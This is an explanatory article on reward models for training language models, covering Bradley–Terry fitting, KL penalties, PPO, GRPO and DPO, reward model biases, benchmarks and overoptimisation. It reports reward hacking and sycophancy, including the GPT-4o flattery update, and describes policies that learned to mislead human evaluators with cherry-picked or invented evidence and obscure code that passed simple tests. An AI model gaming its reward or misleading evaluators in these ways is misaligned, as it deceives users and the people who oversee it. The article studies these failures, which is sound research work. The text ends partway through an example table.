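# Reward models for training language models, and the use of critiques to improve their scores

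## What is a reward model, and how does its score train a language model?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers use these scores to train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts, receives a number for each, and changes so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy. For any prompt, the policy defines a probability distribution over possible answers, and training moves probability from some answers to others.

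Responses to some prompts are easy to score. For an arithmetic problem, a few lines of code can compare the model's answer with the known one. But most requests to language models are not arithmetic. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI's contractors sorted the prompts that customers had sent in. About 57% were open-ended writing and brainstorming, and only about 18% were classification and question answering. No formula separates a good letter of condolence from a poor one, but a person who sees both can usually pick the better one.

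People cannot grade every answer in place of the formula, because training uses too many. The reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT used 256,000 answers. At a minute each, grading them would take more than 4,000 hours, and the next run would need the same work again because a changed policy writes different answers. Runs have grown since then. Nvidia's report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives a batch size of 8,192, so thirty-odd update steps use at least as many answers as InstructGPT's whole run. Developers can instead collect a modest number of human judgements, train a model to predict them, and use that model to grade the answers.

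### The training loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games before it was used for chatbots. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict the picks, and its predictions served as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips, which are hard to capture in a handwritten reward formula, from 900 comparisons gathered in under an hour. People judged less than 1% of the agents' behaviour.

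Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons instead of scores because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons. They also kept collecting comparisons while the agent trained. When they collected them all at the start, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally over and over.

Other researchers had already carried the recipe over to text summaries when Ouyang and colleagues applied it to instructions of every kind. They began by fine-tuning GPT-3 on answers that a team of about 40 contractors had written, which gave the policy a reasonable starting point. The loop then runs like this:

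1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt and a labeller ranks them. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each with a better and a worse answer.
2. The developer fits a scalar reward model to the pairs. OpenAI took a language model of 6 billion parameters and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number.
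3. The policy samples answers to a fresh batch of prompts.
4. The reward model scores each answer.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that the higher-scoring answers become more probable, and the loop returns to the sampling step.

InstructGPT's training repeated the cycle of sampling, scoring and updating about 500 times, with 512 answers each time. A developer can also ask labellers to compare answers from the improved policy, then fit a new reward model. OpenAI did some of this, though most of its comparisons came from the earlier, supervised models. It used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model to score policies of every size, up to 175 billion parameters, because larger reward models were less stable to train and needed more compute to run.

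The results made the method standard. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full GPT-3. But the reward model had learned the preferences of a particular group of people, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge. When they tested reward models on labellers whose choices were not in the training data, the models predicted 69.6% of the choices, which is close to the 72.6% rate at which labellers agreed with one another. The 69.6% figure is a static accuracy, meaning the share of a fixed set of test pairs on which the model's ranking matches the label.

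In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, since both supply the signal that the learner follows. Unlike the score in an Atari game, which is correct by definition, a reward model's score is an estimate learned from data and can be wrong.

### From comparisons to scores

Labellers supply choices, and training needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The model sets the probability that a labeller prefers A to B at

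P(A over B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Chess ratings follow the same logic, as Christiano and colleagues point out: the gap between two players' Elo points gives an estimate of how probable it is that one beats the other.

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model puts the chance that a labeller prefers A at 73%. If the labeller did prefer A, the loss on this pair is −log(0.73), or 0.31 with natural logarithms. If the labeller preferred B, the model had given that choice a probability of only 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. Two equal scores cost 0.69 either way. Training lowers the average of

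loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

over all the pairs. The force with which one pair pulls its two scores apart equals one minus the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. For the pair above that is 0.27 when the model has the order right and 0.73 when it has the order wrong, so most of the learning comes from pairs that the model misorders or finds close.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. If we add 5 to both scores in the example, they become 6.2 and 5.2, but the gap is still 1, the probability is still 0.73, and the loss is still 0.31. The training loss also stays the same if we add 5 to the score of every answer to this prompt and subtract 3 from the score of every answer to the next. So if an answer to one prompt scores 6.2 and an answer to another scores 1.2, that is no reason to think the first answer is better. In *Direct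 Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) formalize this by defining two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt.

The network uses the same weights for every prompt, so its scores do not vary randomly from prompt to prompt, but the loss does not put them on a common scale. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero. This shift added the same constant to every score, so it did not make scores for different prompts any more comparable.

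Bradley–Terry also assumes that one number per answer can account for people's choices. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8* for the RLHF Book, this assumption fits badly: preferences drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, have several dimensions, and can be circular on complex material. If labellers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, equally often and equally firmly, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences, and the best fit gives all three answers the same score. The model also assumes that the chance of a "wrong" choice shrinks towards zero as the gap in quality grows, but tired labellers press the wrong button at a steady rate. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that 10% of the responses were random.

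### What the policy maximises

Once the reward model exists, the developer wants the policy's answers to score well and also wants the policy to stay near its starting point. The standard objective, in the form that Rafailov and colleagues give it, is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The average runs over prompts x from the training set and answers y sampled from the policy, so the first term is the mean score of the policy's current answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers. It is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that the reference policy would rarely give. The coefficient β sets how much the mean score must rise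 to offset a given increase in the divergence.

InstructGPT used a β of 0.02. If training made an answer 100 times as probable as it was under the reference policy, the log-ratio would be 4.6 and the answer's reward would fall by about 0.09.

The penalty serves two purposes. First, it keeps the policy close to the reference policy, where the reward model's scores are most reliable because labellers compared answers from similar models. If the policy moves further away, it can produce poor answers that still score well, a problem known as overoptimisation. Second, the penalty preserves variety in the output. Without it, the best strategy would be to give the single top-scoring answer to each prompt every time.

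The objective has an exact solution, and it shows what β does. The ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

If two answers are equally probable under the reference policy and have the earlier scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the ideal policy with β = 1 is 2.7 times as likely to produce the better-scored answer. With β = 0.1, it is about 22,000 times as likely. A weak penalty therefore lets a small difference in score almost completely determine which of the two answers the policy produces, whether or not the reward model was right about them. Actual training runs move toward the ideal policy but don't reach it. The arbitrary offset in the scores does no harm here, because adding a constant to all scores for one prompt multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels.

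Even with the penalty, InstructGPT got worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues reversed much of this decline by mixing ordinary next-word training into the updates. Some developers now leave the penalty out. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes omitting it when training on mathematics, science and code, to speed up improvement. The rewards there depend on whether an answer is right or wrong, which probably makes the penalty less necessary than it is with a reward model trained on human preferences.

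### Updating the policy

The words sampled for an answer are discrete and do not vary smoothly with the network's weights, so the developer cannot send a gradient from the score straight back into the policy, as they would in ordinary training. Reinforcement learning algorithms instead change the probability of the words the policy has already written, raising it in that context if the answer did better than expected and lowering it if the answer did worse. The advantage is the amount by which the answer did better or worse than expected.

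To tell whether an answer did "better than expected", proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, needs an estimate of the expected reward. This comes from a second network, the value model. It is easy to confuse with the reward model, especially because OpenAI started InstructGPT's value model from a copy of its reward model. The reward model is trained on human preferences to score finished answers. The value model is trained on the rewards from the run itself to predict, from an unfinished answer, the reward that the current policy will end up with. If the reward model is wrong, the policy learns the wrong thing, but an inaccurate value model mostly makes learning slower and less steady, because its prediction is only a baseline used to make the updates less noisy.

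The Chinese company DeepSeek found the value model a nuisance, for reasons it set out in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a great deal of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, since the reward arrives only at the last word and the value model must make a forecast at every word. DeepSeek's replacement, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expectation:

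advantage of answer i = (reward of i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the policy writes four answers to one prompt, with rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every word of the first answer receives an advantage of 1.41 and becomes more probable, every word of the last becomes less probable, and the two middle answers have no effect. As in PPO, a clipping rule limits how much one update can improve the objective by changing a word's probability. GRPO also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss, where it does not affect the mean or standard deviation.

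GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so an offset that applies to a whole prompt cancels out and scores are never compared across prompts. The *DeepSeekMath* report notes that this suits reward models, which learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. If all four answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, the rewards 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 produce exactly the same advantages as 2, 1, 1 and 0. If a reward model can tell good answers from terrible ones but orders similar answers by noise, it will therefore push the policy just as hard when the differences are meaningless. The variant in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) does not have this property, because it subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

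DeepSeek first ran GRPO with a learned reward model, although people now associate the method with rewards that a program computes. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each of about 144,000 math questions, and the model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

Another method, best-of-n selection, uses the scores without training the policy. The policy writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Among the four answers above, that is the one with reward 2. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies the idea to software agents that have already done some damage on a computer. A language model proposes several plans for repairing the damage, and a reward model that the researchers trained on people's choices between such plans picks one. Best-of-n selection takes more computation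 at the time of use, because the policy writes n answers for every one delivered, and it does not improve the policy.

### Other sources of reward

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, keeps the preference pairs and dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the exact solution above and turned it round. If each reward function has its ideal policy, then a policy also implies a reward function for which it is ideal, namely

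h(x, y) = β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two answers to one prompt, so the extra term drops out, and the loss on a pair becomes −log σ(h(x, preferred) − h(x, rejected)). This is the reward model's loss with the policy's own log-ratios in place of the scores. Take β at 0.1, and suppose training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected one by 3. The gap is 0.1 × 5, or 0.5, the implied preference probability is 0.62 and the loss 0.47.

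DPO needs no sampling or reinforcement learning, and it matched or outperformed PPO in the original experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters. But it learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas a reward model grades the answers that the policy writes during training, including kinds of answer that no labeller has seen. Grading these new answers is the reward model's advantage over DPO, but it also causes most of the reward model's problems.

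In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model compares the answers instead of a human labeller, usually following written instructions about what to favour. The developer then fits a reward model to its choices or uses its verdicts directly as the reward. The objective and the update are the same as with human feedback. Rafailov and colleagues describe an early example in which people wrote only a text rubric on safety or harmlessness and a language model produced the preference data.

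A verifiable reward comes from a program, with no learned judgement involved. The program checks whether the answer matches a known result or whether the code passes its tests, and returns a score such as 1 or 0. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces the formal statement of this approach to a 2024 paper by Lambert and colleagues. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, lists its advantages: the program always gives the same score and costs almost nothing to run, the developer knows exactly what the policy is being trained to do, and the policy has fewer flaws to exploit than in a learned approximation. The guide recommends making the task verifiable wherever possible, but says that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way.

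A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt. A language model judges the answer on each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into a reward. This method is more structured than a general impression but less exact than a check against a right answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning beyond tasks with a right answer, though the method depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

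### Where laboratories still use learned rewards

The recent evidence comes from developers that release their models' weights and publicly describe their training. It may not apply to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

The case for learned rewards looked weak in January 2025. DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero, a model that reasons at length before it answers, using only rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, a 2026 paper that reconstructs the project, quotes DeepSeek's reason for avoiding neural reward models: they "may suffer from reward hacking in the large-scale reinforcement learning process". Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of doing the task better. DeepSeek also gave up on reward models that score each step of a solution, partly because of reward hacking and partly because steps are hard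 to define.

Some developers still do without a learned reward when every task has an exact check. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the software company JetBrains, explains that every training prompt allowed a programmatic test, so the team never had to fit a reward model whose noise might swamp the signal. Few general assistants can be trained only on such tasks, and the reports on them describe using learned rewards for the rest. Z.ai combined three signals to train GLM-5 for conversation, writing, role-play and translation, and *GLM-5* describes the trade-offs. Rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Outcome reward models, which score the finished answer, give steady signals and train efficiently but are easier to exploit. Generative reward models, which are language models that write their assessments as text, are harder to exploit, but their scores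 vary more from one reading to the next. The report argues for combining the three signals but does not measure how much each contributes.

StepFun, another Chinese developer, also divides the work by type of task. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that, for prompts without a checkable answer, a generative reward model compares each response with a fixed reference response. The reward is in effect a win rate minus a penalty for length. Nvidia did something similar for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), with 16 responses to each prompt. The judge read only the final answers, and the reasoning before them rapidly grew longer, so the team added a bonus for responses shorter than others in the same group.

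Learned rewards are now also used for tasks whose results can be checked. For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI uses a rule-based reward for reasoning and agent tasks, then adds generative reward models to grade qualities such as relevance, level of detail and appearance, since code that passes its tests can still be unpleasant to use. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*, the team also varies the rubrics to limit reward hacking. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. Its reward combines a language model's rubric score with an exact check in a ratio of nine to one. The exact check is meant to guard against reward hacking, but if the ratio is a plain weighting, the check can shift the total by at most a tenth of the scale.

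The term "verifiable" has broadened to include tasks whose answers are checked by a language model. StepFun counts science and mathematics questions as verifiable but uses a model to decide whether an answer is correct, because in its tests this beat a rule-based checker by 2.0% on average. Z.ai also uses judge models for some of the right-or-wrong verdicts in its reasoning training. Checking an answer against a reference is much easier than assessing a poem, but a language model can still make mistakes that a string comparison would not.

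DeepSeek has returned to learned rewards in a different form. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it replaces scalar reward models, which need many human labels, with a generative reward model that grades answers against rubrics. The policy itself is the reward model, and DeepSeek trains it to judge and answer at the same time. The report describes the resulting scores as highly robust and attributes this to the model's reasoning before it gives a verdict.

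## What mistakes do reward models learn from their training data?

A reward model learns whatever helps it predict the labels in its training data, even if that has nothing to do with how good an answer is. Some errors come from labellers who disagree, which makes some of the labels nearly random. Others come from labellers who agree on a wrong answer because it convinces them. Even when the labels are sound, the model may learn a surface cue, such as length, that goes with quality in the training data but not elsewhere. Adding labellers averages out disagreement, but it doesn't help if the same wrong answer convinces everyone or if the same cue is present throughout the data.

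### Labellers who disagree

InstructGPT's reward model predicted the choices of its training labellers 72.4% of the time and those of new labellers 69.6% of the time. Both rates are close to how often the training labellers agreed with one another (72.6%), but the new labellers agreed with one another more often (77.3%).

The highest accuracy a model can reach in predicting labellers' choices depends on how their disagreement is spread across the pairs. Suppose that everyone agrees on 45% of the pairs and labellers choose at random on the rest. Two labellers then agree on the 45% plus half of the remainder, or about 73%, and no model can predict individual choices better than that. Now suppose instead that all pairs are equally hard, and each labeller picks the majority's answer 84% of the time. Two labellers agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², which is again about 73%, but a model that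 always picked the majority's answer would be right 84% of the time. The published averages fit both cases, so OpenAI's 72.4% could be close to the highest possible accuracy or more than ten points below it.

Disagreement among labellers also changes what a score means. If half of them want short answers and half want detailed ones, the Bradley–Terry fit gives a short and a detailed answer the same score, even though every labeller prefers one to the other.

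### Labellers who approve wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people approve wrong answers before and after reinforcement learning. They trained policies to answer questions about long reading passages and to write programs. Both tasks had known right answers, so the researchers could check each evaluator's verdict. Evaluators had roughly three to ten minutes per item. After reinforcement learning, evaluators approved more of the policies' answers, even though the policies were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 on the programs.

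The trained policies cherry-picked or invented evidence for wrong answers. On the programming task, they wrote harder-to-read code that passed the simple tests people tended to run. A time limit probably makes people easier to mislead, but paid labellers work under time pressure too. Labels collected this way record that an answer was convincing, and more labels from the same people would only reinforce the same mistake in the reward model.

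### Cues that stand in for quality

Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the pairs in a dataset, perhaps because longer answers tend to be more complete. A reward model that could use only length would minimise its loss by scoring the longer answer 0.41 higher, since σ(0.41) is 0.60. But once training rewards length, a policy can lengthen its answers without making them more complete, and the relation between length and quality in the dataset no longer holds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general effect of reducing a complicated judgement to one number. The number still reflects easily measured traits such as length and deference, which a policy can produce more easily than it can improve its reasoning.

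In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that reward models learn to favour longer answers. They trained reward models on three public preference datasets and then trained policies against them. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after policy training, much of the gain in reward disappeared, because it had come from longer answers. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only length, and this reproduced most of the improvement previously credited to learned rewards. Their attempts to remove the bias by changing the reward model's data or the reinforcement learning worked in some settings but not others.

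Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origin in preference data. They had a language model describe the answers in about 15,000 pairs from a public dataset of human choices, using features such as truthfulness, authority and agreement with the user, then used a regression to estimate which features people favoured. Agreement with the user's stated beliefs was among the strongest predictors, and raised an answer's chance of being chosen by up to about six percentage points when the other features were equal.

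The same researchers tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on common misconceptions. The model scored a well-written answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake did much better, though for the hardest misconceptions the model still preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Human raters also chose the sycophantic answer more often as the misconceptions got harder, so some of the model's apparent reliance on cues comes from errors in the human labels.

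On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and anger, and urge them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. Offline evaluations and trials with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. It did not publish how much each signal had contributed, so the diagnosis rests on its own judgement.

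### How accurate are current reward models?

Researchers usually look for the errors reward models learn from their training data by measuring static accuracy. Benchmarks reduce disagreement over which answer is better by using pairs in which one answer is better for a verifiable reason.

RM-Bench (2024) tests reward models for two weaknesses, which *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes as insensitivity to subtle differences in content and susceptibility to style. The benchmark covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. The wrong answer in each pair contains a small planted error, and both answers come in several styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. On the easy set the correct answer has the more elaborate style, on the normal set the styles match, and on the hard set the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The scores below, taken from a larger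 comparison in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), are percentages of pairs ranked correctly. Random guessing would score 50 on every set.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |

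The first model scores 47 points lower on the hard set than on the easy set. Its hard-set score is below chance, so style outweighed correctness there more often than not. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which has the highest scores in the table on the normal and hard sets, still loses 22 points. *Patterning in Practice* also trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the Skywork preference data, and it scored 42.4 on the hard set, almost exactly the same as the 27-billion-parameter model. That suggests the bias comes more from the data than from the model's size.

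*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests a wider range of skills with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them real user requests that no earlier benchmark had used. For most prompts, the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The method for checking labels varies by domain. A program checks whether an answer obeyed a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u", and people verified every mathematics item. For factual accuracy, two language models judged each answer separately, and the researchers kept only the answers on which both agreed, so errors that both models make can remain.

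A sixth domain, called Ties, contains questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well there if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and keeps the gap between right and wrong answers larger than the gaps among the right ones. Ordinary accuracy does not measure the size of these gaps.

Models that had led the original RewardBench scored 20 or more points lower on the new one. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, had the best result in 2025, at 84.1. It picked the on-topic answer 98.4% of the time, but the answer that followed a precise instruction only 66.3%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, averaged 79.5. It was better than the Skywork model at mathematics, scoring 89.8 to Skywork's 77.6, but worse at picking on-topic answers.

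A year later, the top scores had barely changed. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 85.0 on RewardBench 2 for a judge built on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, and lists the same small Skywork model at 84.1. On RM-Bench, the Skywork model still scored higher, at 92.8 to the judge's 91.5. A version of the judge built on a 122-billion-parameter model scored lower on both benchmarks than the 27-billion-parameter version. The comparison does not include frontier models from late 2026, which may well do better.

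High scores on these benchmarks do not carry over to every kind of text. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tested reward models on long research reports and found that scalar models that did well on the standard benchmarks did poorly, while generative models did better. Even the leading proprietary models barely passed when ranking four reports.

### Tests on law and compliance

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, June 2026) tests scalar reward models on professional advice, where a fluent mistake can be harmful. Its benchmark, RewardHackBench, has 1,203 pairs of good and flawed answers, of which 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys admitted to the New York bar drafted or revised the questions and the good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to introduce one specific flaw while keeping its length, structure and tone, and three law students reviewed the pairs under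 the attorneys' supervision. The flawed answers average 1.01 times the length of the good ones, so length bias cannot explain a wrong choice.

One question concerns a tenant who has withheld rent over mould and broken heating and now faces eviction. The good answer explains the defences, the procedure and the factors courts consider. The flawed answer gives much the same information but also cites fabricated or unsupported legal authority.

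Eight open models, from 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of the test pairs. The averages hide large differences between flaws:

| Flaw in the worse answer | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Invented legal sources | 34% | 98% |
| One element of a legal test missing | 46% | 79% |
| Burden of proof reversed | 87% | 100% |
| Reasoning bent towards the user's preferred outcome | 51% | 99% |
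| Appropriate caveats removed | 21% | 77% |

Five of the eight models rejected reasoning slanted towards the user's view at least 90% of the time, which is better than the 2023 work on sycophancy would suggest. But no model rejected more than 77% of the flawed answers that dropped words such as "likely" and "in most cases" and presented uncertain conclusions as settled. A policy trained against such a model would receive more reward for sounding certain. Larger models were not reliably better. The 20-billion-parameter model averaged 80%, below two models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

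Liu and colleagues also proposed a repair that needs no further training. A scalar reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, h, and computes the score as a weighted sum, w · h. For each type of flaw, they took the pairs that a model had got wrong and computed the average change in h from the good answer to the flawed one, which gives a direction for that flaw. They subtracted from w the part along those directions, so that movement along them no longer raised the score.

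The edit improved accuracy on the targeted flaws by about 21 points on average. On the other flaws, accuracy rose for five models and fell by up to two points for three. Seven of the eight models also improved on RM-Bench's hard set. However, RM-Mistral accounted for about half of the total gain, and the researchers had chosen the strength of the edit partly based on RM-Bench results. Removing only a general direction for style left average accuracy on the targeted flaws unchanged, so a preference for polished style does not fully explain the models' errors. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy against the edited models.

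### Why accuracy is an incomplete measure

Malik and colleagues tested whether a more accurate reward model produces a better policy, using best-of-n selection and PPO. In best-of-n selection, 113 reward models each picked from 16 answers, and their RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. With PPO, tested on 17 reward models, the relation mostly disappeared. Low-scoring reward models produced weak policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the top scorers hardly improved the policy because they descended from a different base model than the policy did.

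An earlier benchmark paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that accuracy best predicted results after training, with a correlation of 0.77 for its full set of measurements. The two findings can both be true, since the strength of the correlation depends on which reward models are in the sample. But there is also reason to expect accuracy to matter more for selection than for training. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of responses, so a reward model that ranks perfectly is always the best choice, whereas reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between scores.

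Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, built a theory on this difference. Their central quantity is the reward variance, which for one prompt is

average of (r(x, y) − mean score)²

over the answers y that the current policy gives. If the variance is small, the policy's likely answers all score about the same, and the gradient that tells the policy which way to move is close to zero. They proved that the time needed to raise the average quality by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes about ten times as long. The bound holds however accurate the reward model is, so a perfect ranking with tiny gaps can teach more slowly than a flawed ranking with wide ones.

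Suppose a policy gives three answers to a prompt with equal probability, and their true qualities are 1, 0.5 and 0. Judge X ranks all three correctly but scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Judge Y scores them 1.0, 0.0 and 0.2, which ranks the middle answer below the worst. In one small update, each answer's probability changes in proportion to its advantage, which is its score minus the mean score if we leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Average quality therefore improves in proportion to the sum over answers of (quality − 0.5) × advantage. For Judge X, that sum is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.01. For Judge Y, whose mean score is 0.4, it is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.40.

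| | Pairs ranked correctly | Improvement, plain scores | Improvement, after GRPO's division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 3 of 3 | 0.01 | 1.22 |
| Judge Y | 2 of 3 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

With plain scores, the model learns 40 times as fast from Judge Y, the less accurate judge, as from Judge X. GRPO reverses this order by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which is 0.008 for Judge X and 0.43 for Judge Y. After the division, small gaps between scores no longer slow learning from a judge that ranks responses correctly.

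Razin and colleagues used a strong reward model as the measure of true quality and trained five weaker ones to imitate its rankings. They also made a perfectly accurate model with low reward variance by multiplying the strong model's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. They then trained a policy of 2.8 billion parameters against each model. The perfectly accurate, low-variance model raised true quality much more slowly than weaker models that ranked only about two-thirds of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. After about half a pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. With a policy of 1 billion parameters, the correlation with variance fell to 0.41, and an average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain better than either alone.

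That comparison used an algorithm called RLOO, which subtracts a baseline but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would largely have cancelled the factor of 0.001, so the perfectly accurate model would probably have done much better. Razin and colleagues did not run this comparison with GRPO.

But the division magnifies noise along with real differences, so narrow gaps make learning noisy instead of slow. If Judge X's scores carry random errors of about 0.02, it will score the poor answer above the great one roughly a quarter of the time. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates that is inversely proportional to the reward variance.

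*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this with a Bradley–Terry reward model and a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the division raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its win rate on creative writing from 61.1% to 68.1%. It made little difference on mathematics with exact right-or-wrong rewards. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division, interpreting it as an automatic adjustment of the step size for each prompt. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) credits it with steadier training but notes that it gives extra weight to prompts on which the rewards hardly vary. Dividing therefore seems sensible when the rewards are reliable and risky when a learned model's scores lie close together.

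A reward model's accuracy also depends on which models wrote the answers in the test. One of the weaker reward models in Razin and colleagues' main experiment had learned only from other models' answers. It correctly ranked 76% of pairs of other models' answers, but only 59% of pairs from the policy it was supposed to train. Another had learned only from the policy's own answers, and it correctly ranked 63% of the other models' pairs and 66% of the policy's. On a benchmark of other models' answers, the first would score 13 points higher, even though the second was more accurate on the policy's answers, which are the ones a reward model grades during training.

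A second experiment by Razin and colleagues did include GRPO, with four public reward models and several policies. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, the reward model with the lowest variance gave the largest gain in true quality, 0.131. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 90.9, gave a gain of 0.067, no better than one that scored 65.4. For other policies, a different reward model worked best or there was no clear difference between the four. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) likewise finds that the most accurate judge on fixed tests need not be the best source of reward.

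## Why can more training against a reward model make answers worse?

A reward model's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus an error. The highest-scoring answers therefore include both good answers and ones that the reward model overrates. Mild optimisation mostly finds the good ones, but stronger optimisation reaches rarer answers, some of which are overrated enough to score higher than any good answer.

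Suppose a policy writes five kinds of answer to a prompt. It writes A, B, C and D equally often, and E only once in 100 attempts.

| Answer | True quality | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −2 | 6 |
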